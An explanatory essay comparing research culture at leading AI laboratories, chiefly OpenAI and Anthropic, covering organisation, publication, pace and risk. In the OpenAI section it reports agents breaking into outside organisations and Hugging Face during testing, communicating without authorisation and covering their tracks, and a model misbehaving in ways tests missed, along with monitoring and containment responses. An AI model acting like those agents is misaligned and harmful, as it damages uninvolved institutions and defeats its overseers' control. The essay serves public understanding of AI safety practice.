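# How research culture differs among the leading AI laboratories

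## What research culture means and which laboratories are compared

A laboratory's research culture is its shared habits for choosing projects, dividing credit, sharing results, setting its pace and handling risk. The phrase comes from universities and public science funding, but it also suits companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), since several began as research groups and most still recruit from academic departments. A few of these companies run frontier laboratories, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These laboratories use much the same techniques and compete for the same small pool of researchers, but they differ in how they organise research, how much they publish, how fast they work and how they treat danger.

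British research bodies mostly use the definition in the Royal Society's *Research culture*: "the behaviours, values, expectations, attitudes and norms of our research communities". The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, adds that culture influences researchers' careers and how they conduct and communicate their work. This definition is very broad. A project team writing for UKRI, the UK's public research funder, gathered 347 research culture initiatives and adopted the Royal Society's wording, but still described the term as loosely defined. Values and expectations are also hard to see from outside, especially at a company that guards trade secrets. A comparison therefore has to start from behaviour, and outsiders can find evidence of four kinds: organisation, publication, pace and attitude to risk.

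### Four parts and their outward signs

The most telling sign of how a laboratory organises research is who starts projects. Individual researchers do so in bottom-up research, while elsewhere managers choose the projects and assign people to them. Author lists hint at how a laboratory gives credit, since a paper with five named authors reflects a different custom from one signed by the company as a whole. A company's divisions are also visible, and they signal to researchers what counts as success. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Elon Musk told the staff of his AI company, xAI, that it would have four core areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a software company that AI agents would run. All four are products or product lines. Divisions for, say, reasoning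 or the inner workings of models would signal a different idea of success.

Publication covers at least two things, research papers and the models themselves. Laboratories can differ in how many papers they publish, how much of their methods they disclose, and how long they hold finished papers. Some companies impose a publication embargo, a fixed delay before release. A laboratory may publish a model's open weights, the trained numerical parameters that let anyone run or alter it, or it may keep the weights and issue only a system card, its own report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A company can be open in some of these ways and closed in others. It may release weights while disclosing little about its training data, or keep its weights secret while publishing long papers on safety.

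A laboratory's pace can be seen in the time between its releases and in the gap between promised and actual release dates. Leaders also talk about pace openly. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk said at the same February meeting, which he then made public.

Attitude to risk is the hardest of the four to observe. Useful evidence includes who can delay a launch, whether they have ever done so, and whether outsiders test a model before its public release. Many laboratories have a written safety framework that links dangerous capabilities to promised safeguards, but the framework shows only what the company intends until a difficult case tests it. Delays are also hard to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported in August that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, but the delay alone does not show whether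 the laboratory was cautious or the model was disappointing.

### The laboratories and their descent

In the mid-2010s, Google owned two of the strongest AI research groups. Google Brain started inside the company in 2011, and DeepMind was a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they thought it dangerous for Google to reach the most powerful AI alone. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Their previous employers included DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind and Meta.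 The two Chinese laboratories have separate origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Qwen out of Alibaba's cloud business.

| Laboratory | Founded | Founders | Owner | Head in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Google, from 2014 | Merged in 2023 |
| Google Brain | 2011 | Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado, Andrew Ng | Google | Merged in 2023 |
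| Google DeepMind | April 2023, by merger of the two above | – | Alphabet, Google's parent | Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| Meta's AI research (FAIR; Meta Superintelligence Labs from June 2025) | 2013 | Mark Zuckerberg, Yann LeCun, Rob Fergus, Serkan Piantino | Meta | Alexandr Wang |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Private investors and staff, under a non-profit foundation's control | Sam Altman |
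| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Public shareholders since November 2026 | Dario Amodei |
| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | March 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven others | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Michael Nicolls, president, under Musk |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Private; Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed it | Liang Wenfeng |
| Qwen | 2023 (first models) | A team at Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | Dayiheng Liu |
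| Mistral | April 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Private investors and founders | Arthur Mensch |

The common origins of some laboratories complicate any comparison. If OpenAI and Anthropic share a habit, Anthropic's founders may have brought it from OpenAI, so the eight laboratories now operating count as fewer than eight independent cases.

Several entries in the last two columns are recent. Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan reported in the same article that Dean was leaving Google after 27 years to co-found a company called Discovery Loop. Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in late November, when *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered his warning that humanity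 may lose control of the technology. The business that Musk founded as xAI has changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July, five months after SpaceX bought it, and in October Musk promised to rename it SpaceXSI (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

### Kinds of evidence and their biases

Companies' own statements are the most plentiful evidence, but they are written for an audience. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) illustrates this with companies' definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person across the board. OpenAI's definition refers to "economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind's to "most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan call such definitions political instruments because the wording affects what observers measure and what the company can put off. Money can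 also depend on them. Leaked documents tied the declaration of AGI at OpenAI to $100 billion in profits, at a time when the company's agreement with Microsoft would have excluded Microsoft from the benefits of AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold may give a company reason to delay or be vague even when nothing technical has changed. Musk, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, had reason to argue that GPT-4 already qualified as AGI.

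*Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Musk said in March 2026 that xAI "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it. The remark is decent evidence that xAI's product was behind, since it appeared to go against his own interest, and such statements normally deserve more trust. It is much weaker evidence about why the product was behind, because nine of the eleven co-founders had already left and Musk was blaming a structure that he was already replacing.

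Stock-market listings also change the incentives. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, and OpenAI is likely to follow in 2027, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Listed companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, which should make their formal filings more reliable than a blog post. They also have a share price to protect. Alphabet's fell by around 5% on the day of the Google DeepMind announcement.

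People who have left a laboratory know it from the inside and can often speak more freely, unless they still hold shares or have signed an agreement not to criticise it. They are not a fair sample, because contented colleagues tend to stay and some leavers go to a rival that benefits from their criticism. The departures themselves are also easy to over-interpret. The Next Web concluded from the loss of all eleven xAI co-founders that the company's problems were organisational and not financial. That may be right, and one of them, Jimmy Ba, reportedly resigned amid tension over demands for better model performance. But the same article describes a $250 billion takeover just before most of the exits, and a labour market in which Meta reportedly offered researchers packages of up to $300 million over four years. Either could have led people to leave even if they had no complaint about how xAI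 did research.

Anonymous sources can reveal matters that nobody will discuss on the record, but readers cannot judge how reliable those sources are. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* relied on two unnamed employees, and Liu's appearance on stage as Qwen's head at an Alibaba conference in September 2026 confirmed their account. In November, by contrast, Alibaba denied an online publisher's report that Zhou Hao, who ran Qwen's post-training (the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves), had left, and it announced a lawsuit, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). The denial is probably true, because a company has little to gain from suing over a fact so easy to check unless the report is wrong, but Alibaba is an interested party.

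Reports about motives are less reliable than reports about appointments. Nobody disputes that Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title, but Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, found two competing explanations for it within a day. The company presented the change as formally completing a move he had already made from daily management towards strategy and science. Nolan reported it alongside a late flagship model and a run of senior departures. These accounts are compatible, and outsiders have little means of weighing one against the other.

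Numerical rankings are less neutral than they look, because someone chooses what to count. Artificial Analysis, which tests models, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first on its index of agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps) but seventh on its general intelligence index, according to *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026). Outside indices that grade laboratories on safety or transparency, rather than capability, share this weakness. Their graders also work largely from what companies disclose, so a laboratory with good private practice that discloses little will score badly.

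Publication counts rise with headcount and omit papers that managers held back, which are often the ones of interest. They also depend on what is counted. DoNews credits Qwen with more than 460 open models, 300,000 derivative models made by others and 3 billion downloads, none of which would appear in a count of conference papers.

Employment data, such as staff profiles and organisation charts, show who works where and for how long, but not why. They also become outdated quickly. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026), an organisation chart last updated on 27 February, showed that the co-founders Guodong Zhang and Toby Pohlen had taken on bigger roles at xAI, but both had left by mid-March.

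Staff surveys come closest to measuring culture directly, because they ask people about the habits and expectations they work under. But the employer usually writes the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. The employer does neither on public review sites, but people with strong feelings are the most likely to post there. For both sources, it helps to know how many staff did not respond.

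### Changes over time and between teams

A description of a laboratory can become outdated within a year or two. Qwen's former lead, Lin Junyang, announced his departure on 4 March 2026. According to DoNews, the technology chief of Alibaba Cloud first stood in for him. Alibaba then merged the model unit with another of its laboratories in a new division directly under the group's chief executive, Wu Yongming, and Liu appeared in public as head on 22 September. Qwen therefore had three leadership arrangements in about six months. At Google, the centre of authority over AI moved from London to California with Kavukcuoglu's appointment.

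New leadership does not by itself prove that habits have changed. Writing about xAI, The Next Web argued that money cannot rebuild a research culture once the people who created it have gone. This assumes that culture depends on particular people. It could equally depend on things a newcomer meets on the first day, such as the review process, the bonus scheme and the deadline, in which case much of it would survive a change of staff. One company's difficulties in one spring are not enough to show which view is right.

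Culture also varies inside a single employer. The University of Edinburgh's *Research Cultures* describes people as belonging to several cultures at once, those of their team, department, university and discipline, and accepts that an institution of Edinburgh's size will have many. The same must hold for a company division such as Meta Superintelligence Labs, which had about 3,000 staff in 2025, or for Google DeepMind, which combined two groups with separate histories. A researcher who trains the next flagship model and a colleague who studies protein structures can give opposite but accurate accounts of the same employer.

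## OpenAI: learning by releasing products

### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's leaders believe that nobody can find all of a model's faults in a laboratory, so the company releases models early, watches how people use and misuse them, corrects the faults, and then releases something slightly stronger. It calls this iterative deployment. Altman gave an early version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT. He wrote that releasing weaker versions of the technology would let the company avoid situations in which it had only one chance to get things right.

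*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, argues at greater length that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends on OpenAI's expectation that AI will improve continuously, with the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Each model would then resemble the next closely enough that releasing it helps a developer prepare for its successor, and a developer that keeps the model in the laboratory loses that experience. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a sudden jump, after which systems that had solved toy problems would begin to change the world. In that case, experience with weak systems would teach little about the strong one, and a developer could only practise for the jump by treating each weak system as if it were dangerous. OpenAI says it did so with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first held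 back.

On this view, releasing a model early is cautious even if it has visible faults, because the public also gets time to adapt. Schools, employers and lawmakers can adjust to a modest tool before they have to deal with a powerful one, and people with bad intentions reveal their methods while the models can still do little harm. If a company worked in private for years and then released one very capable model, everyone would face these problems at once, and its safety staff would have only laboratory tests to go by.

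OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case from inside the company. A limited group of staff had begun to use a model that could work unattended for very long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole run of actions instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access. The company saw the episode as support for iterative deployment because "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

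"Deployment" has a broader meaning here than it did in 2023, when it meant releasing a product to the public. In this case, nobody outside the company had the model. The broader meaning makes the argument easier to defend, since a developer can learn from use while keeping the number of users small. It also means that a model can cause harm through deployment before any launch.

OpenAI's leaders sounded more guarded by September. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the world will need powerful AI for defence but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. OpenAI also promised to press for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Neither statement retracts the case for learning by release, but both imply that there is a point beyond which the company should not simply carry on.

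### How OpenAI organises research

The most detailed public description of daily work at OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had co-founded the software company Segment. He joined in May 2024, left about thirteen months later, and published *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that July. Willison (2025) linked to it in a post of the same title and remarked that he had not seen such detail anywhere else, which also means that readers had little to check it against.

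OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while French-Owen worked there. After one year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. He wrote that growing so quickly breaks everything from reporting lines to hiring, and that nearly every leader was doing a very different job from two or three years before.

Research was bottom-up. When he arrived and asked for the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. The head of the project to build Codex, a coding agent, advised him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Small groups began projects without asking permission, and others joined if the work looked promising. Three or four Codex prototypes were circulating before the company decided to launch one. Managers influenced research mainly by getting researchers interested in a problem, and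 the best managers could see how separate efforts might fit into one large training run.

Historically, promotion at OpenAI had also depended on having good ideas and carrying them out, and some very capable leaders were poor at presentations and office politics. French-Owen thought this was changing a little as the company hired more senior people from outside.

This approach applies iterative deployment to the company's own work, by trying many things and putting people behind whatever works. French-Owen described its drawbacks. He saw about half a dozen software libraries that did the same sort of job, because whichever team was doing the work made the decision. Problems that researchers found boring, or considered solved, probably got neglected. He was talking about research, but much of safety engineering is boring in the same way, since tasks like checking permissions and isolating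 test machines rarely earn anyone recognition.

Almost all communication went through the messaging service Slack. French-Owen recalled receiving about ten e-mails in his whole time there. Executives regularly joined discussions on Slack, and the company could change direction very quickly.

OpenAI was informal but also quite secretive. He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Even so, he often read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally, and outsiders ran automated accounts to watch for signs of new features. In response, OpenAI divided Slack into workspaces with different permissions and guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely.

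### The Codex launch

These habits produced Codex, which OpenAI launched in May 2025. In November 2024, the company had set a goal of releasing a coding agent in 2025. By February, several internal tools were working well, rival coding products were multiplying, and staff felt pressure to launch their own.

French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help. A week later OpenAI merged two teams, which he called slightly chaotic, and the sprint began. The combined team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager. When it needed more people to meet the launch date, it asked the managers of ChatGPT's engineers, and two experienced people arrived the next day. A company that assigns staff once a quarter might have taken months to act on the request.

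The team went from its first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. In that time it built the isolated environment in which the agent runs, sped up the copying of users' code into it, and adapted a model to edit code. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends. His newborn woke at 5:30, and he went back to the office at seven. The night before the launch, five people stayed until four in the morning to update OpenAI's main server software, then returned for the announcement at eight.

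OpenAI took a risk with the design of Codex. Users would give it a task, leave it alone, and receive a pull request, which is a proposed change to a body of code. That suits an agent that can work for hours, but French-Owen admitted that the models of the time could manage only minutes and that nobody was sure what they could really do. OpenAI released the product anyway and let users find out, whereas a more cautious company might have waited for the models to improve.

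Within 53 days, Codex had generated 630,000 pull requests in public projects, or nearly 12,000 a day. French-Owen divided the total by the number of engineers on the team and got about 78,000 each. The demand was clearly real, but the per-engineer figure overstates the team's contribution. In a footnote, he credits several other teams whose earlier work made the sprint possible, and he attributes the immediate surge of users to Codex's place in the ChatGPT sidebar. The total also doesn't show how many of the pull requests were accepted.

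He describes the engineering and design work of the seven weeks but doesn't mention safety testing. This omission from a personal memoir is weak evidence either way, since other people at OpenAI may well have done the testing and an engineer on the product side would not necessarily have seen it.

### What one engineer could not see

French-Owen warned that OpenAI's culture varied between teams. Some teams worked at high speed all the time while others monitored long training runs, and research, product and sales worked to different timescales. Colleagues who had been there longer were more likely to see the company as a research laboratory or a non-profit. He was a recent arrival who built products, so his account is stronger on how products were developed than on how researchers chose what to study.

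He also joined at a difficult time to judge how OpenAI had changed, six months after the board briefly dismissed Altman and in the same month that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Sutskever and Leike had led the team responsible for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and listed a string of researchers who left after them. French-Owen never worked at OpenAI during the earlier period that these people were comparing with the present. His estimate that growth alone explains about 70% of leaders' departures is a guess, and Altman has since given another reason for the safety researchers' departures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that he told the New Yorker his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety.

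French-Owen found more safety work at OpenAI than the company's critics had led him to expect. Many people worked on it, mostly on practical dangers such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. Fewer worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as an AI that seeks power. The division between practical and theoretical risks now looks dated. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks.

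He also complained that most of the safety work went unpublished. OpenAI has since opened a blog for shorter research posts on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Its first post, *Hello World*, describes safety research as the shared work of many teams. The blog partly addresses his complaint, though readers cannot tell from it how much work remains unpublished.

Accounts from 2026 support what he wrote about open discussion, at least until recently. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described a workplace where staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult outside safety experts. They also noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote this just after OpenAI dismissed them, for what the company said was mishandling sensitive information, and they feared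 that the norms were shifting. They had reason to be bitter about the company, so their praise for its earlier habits deserves some weight.

Later reporting gives less support to French-Owen's claim that the best ideas tend to win. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives to raise an alarm months before the company's agents went out of control. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. This case does not prove that executives usually ignore warnings. But French-Owen's examples of good ideas winning are all ideas for things to build, and he gives no example of a junior employee who persuaded the company to wait. Employees may therefore have little power to stop work, even if the culture makes it easy for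 them to start it.

### Robinson's objection and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He knew the part of the company that French-Owen could not see. In October 2026 he resigned and explained why in The Atlantic.

Robinson accepted that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but objected that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The failures also get bigger as the systems become more capable, so a method that was tolerable for a chatbot eventually becomes intolerable, even if the company practises it as well as before. His main example was OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face,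 a platform for sharing AI models, and the further unauthorised activity that OpenAI kept discovering afterwards.

Robinson wanted AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports". Managers there assume that somebody will eventually make a mistake, so they plan slowly and use several layers of protection to keep any single mistake from causing a disaster. At OpenAI, Robinson never met a colleague who had worked on making aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

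Much of this is a complaint about culture, and Robinson thought that new rules would not be enough to fix it. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working and well-meaning, but too busy sprinting between launches to consider large changes. French-Owen remembered a very similar pace on Codex, but he counted it among the company's great strengths, whereas Robinson resigned over it. Robinson also doubted that OpenAI could reform itself, and called for stronger incentives from outside. He acknowledged in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak was his alone.

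OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also said the company was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside evaluators, and introducing monitoring that catches worrying behaviour earlier in training.

The company had evidence for the claim about pausing. In August it had halted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards and rewrote its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September it shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. These were expensive decisions for a company competing with other labs. But they do not fully answer Robinson's criticism, because the August pause came after an unreleased model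 had already reached outside systems during a test, and stopping after a failure is part of the method he was criticising.

### How far the objection reaches

Trial and error works well when people notice the error, can repair the damage, and can apply the lesson next time. These conditions mostly hold when a chatbot invents references or flatters its users. Users complain, the developer retrains the model, and the correction helps with the next model. No test laboratory could imitate the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, so withholding such a model would mainly delay the discovery of its faults. Robinson is right that periodic failures are certain here too, but they do little enough harm to accept.

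Releasing an agent that can break into other organisations' computers is much harder to defend on these grounds. The harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to the trial, and nobody can recall data once it has leaked. Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. The News International reported that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' activity. OpenAI itself cautioned in 2025 that findings from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Where a single failure could be irreparable, Robinson's argument seems right, because developers using this method learn only after something has failed.

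OpenAI's written policy already makes an exception for such cases. In its 2025 statement, the company accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh its benefits, in which case it would probably test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to make. OpenAI (2026) repeated in May that its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, governs the most serious risks. In 2025 it had even named nuclear power as one of the fields from which it borrows layered defences. The two sides therefore agree about the most dangerous capabilities in their stated positions, but Robinson disputes whether OpenAI really had those layers in place.

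The Hugging Face breach supports him on this. OpenAI proposed to confine models to secure testing if they were too risky to release, but the breach happened during testing, when containment failed. His best example is therefore poor evidence against releasing products in steps, though it weakens the case for OpenAI's exception for risky models.

The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because reactor engineers understand the physics of what they are containing and can list most of the ways it might go wrong, while nobody has such a list for AI models. OpenAI made this argument in July, and Robinson conceded the point when he called the industry's measures of a model's values coarse and asked for a new science of control. Some layers of protection, such as a sealed network or strict limits on permissions, work even if nobody understands why the model misbehaved. Reactor operators and airlines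 also learn from accidents and near misses, so redundancy can be combined with learning from failure.

Those industries also require an operator to show that a plant is safe before it runs. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, thought the company was moving towards the opposite rule. Fortune (2025) reported his criticism that its new statement on safety favoured release unless someone had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. A company could practise iterative deployment and still require a positive case for safety before each release, with a stricter standard as the models grow more capable. It would move more slowly than the Codex team did, and it would sometimes abandon a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

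## Anthropic: studying safety while building leading models

According to former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some said that Altman and Dario Amodei had also clashed personally. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, but it now builds the same kind of model as OpenAI and competes with it for the lead. Its founders defend this with an argument in several steps, and most disputes about Anthropic, including those among its staff, are about one of those steps.

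### The argument for working at the frontier

The argument starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it. In 2019 several of the future founders developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as its size and training data increase. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) infers from these laws that rapid progress will probably continue, because training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope and developers could spend much more. If many companies and governments can build such models, one company's refusal will not stop others from building them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that abstaining either deprives people of AI's benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

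Anthropic also claims that safety research needs access to the most capable models, and in 2023 it gave several reasons. Some of the worst dangers, such as a model deceiving the people who train it, might appear only in systems of nearly human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how well their methods work as models grow. And if future models turn out to be too dangerous to build, only people with access to large models could produce convincing proof. In September 2026, Amodei compared slowing down in 2023 to study alignment with experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

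The founders also believe that a careful laboratory at the front can set standards that others copy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and describes how it is supposed to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. Responsible habits also attract good researchers, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same habits. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Customers can have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reported that many of the company's precautions against catastrophe had also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which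 most businesses want.

If all this is right, the world faces less risk if Anthropic builds leading models than if it abstains. The founders attach a condition to this conclusion. In 2023 they acknowledged that AI safety might prove unsolvable, in which case the company's job would be to collect the evidence and warn people. Amodei repeated in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

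These steps do not all require the same position in the race. To study dangerous behaviour, a laboratory needs models that are close to the best, but not necessarily the best. Anthropic at first acted accordingly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The case for leading rests almost entirely on the race to the top. After the White House signed a safety accord with AI companies in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled that remark better. In a footnote to his November essay, he adds that the race to the top also works for a company that is not leading, but less powerfully. How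 much less matters a great deal to Anthropic's strategy, and the public evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience of recruiting.

### How research and safety work fit together

Anthropic divided its research into three kinds in 2023. Capability research makes models better at all kinds of tasks. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods to make models more honest and less harmful, and "alignment science" checks whether those methods work. The company compared alignment capabilities researchers to the defenders in a security exercise and alignment science researchers to the attackers. All three groups work on the same models, so the safety researchers study what the capability researchers build.

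The boundary between safety and capability research is blurred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both better behaved and easier to sell. People in AI safety have long argued about whether developing it counted as safety research. Anthropic says it did, because later safety methods built on it. In late 2026 the company also reassigned a substantial number of capability researchers to safety, which would have been difficult if the two groups had little in common.

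Anthropic's work on biological weapons is a clear case of safety research changing a released model. In an uplift trial, researchers test how much further people get with a dangerous task when a model helps them. Amodei wrote in October 2026, in a reply to the campaigner Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, that such trials had given worrying results. Anthropic therefore put strong biological safeguards on its models, and it has since blocked what may have been attempts to use them for weapons. Amodei listed the safeguards among several measures that had been very costly commercially, and Mowshowitz, summarizing the list, called them "crazy aggressive bio filtering". The case supports the claim that safety research needs access to strong models, since a trial with a weak model would have found little to worry about. It doesn't show that a company has to lead, because a developer with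 the second- or third-best model could run the same trial. Anthropic also needed the safeguards partly because it had built the model.

Some people from the safety community work directly on the product. Joe Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, mostly investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how much harm it could do. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the decision at length and said he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it.

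By 2026 much of the daily work went through AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Managers hired a smaller share of junior technical staff than before and put more weight on autonomy and judgement. Anthropic published this study about itself, and it has an interest in showing that its product changes how people work. But the finding about reading time is unflattering, because the company's safety depends on people noticing what models do.

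### Leadership by essay

Dario Amodei does much of his leading in writing. He sends staff long memos on Slack, publishes essays, and gives company-wide talks twice a month that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). At these talks he opens a long document and speaks frankly about AI, politics, war and society. 新智元's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), a Chinese summary of a profile in The Information, adds that he leaves pay, organisation and staffing almost entirely to his sister Daniela, and that he argues with employees on Slack bluntly and as an equal.

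This is quite different from the bottom-up habits that French-Owen described at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive spends much of his effort shaping what employees believe about the world, and presumably relies on those beliefs to guide their choices. Amodei was already doing this at OpenAI, where he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed printed copies to colleagues, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of the same profile. One investor in Anthropic said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Others complained that he ignored the advice of experienced people in the technology industry.

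Anthropic also hired for belief in its mission. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Recruits had to pass a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. A hiring manager warned one unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

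Ivan Vendrov went through this process in late 2022 and described it in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026). After his interviews, a co-founder took him aside to talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said the government would do nothing until it was too late, and the co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov says that was when he decided to join. A recruiter then asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. Vendrov reconstructed these conversations from memory several years later, and he warns that they reflect one junior employee's experience over a short period.

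Anthropic's founders have stayed together for a long time by industry standards. Dario and Daniela Amodei still run the company, and other co-founders stood beside them at its stock-market listing, whereas xAI has lost all of Musk's co-founders. This continuity probably helps keep the company's mission stable, but it may also preserve old quarrels. Some employees joke that Dario suffers from "Sama derangement syndrome", after Sam Altman's nickname.

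New staff have had much less time to absorb this. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and that investor Paul Kedrosky estimates their median tenure at about nine months. This is an outsider's estimate, and such a figure would reflect fast hiring more than departures. Amodei reportedly worries that new recruits have not come for the mission (Landymore, 2026), though the article's headline, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, is much harsher than the concern it reports.

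### Coxon's resignation

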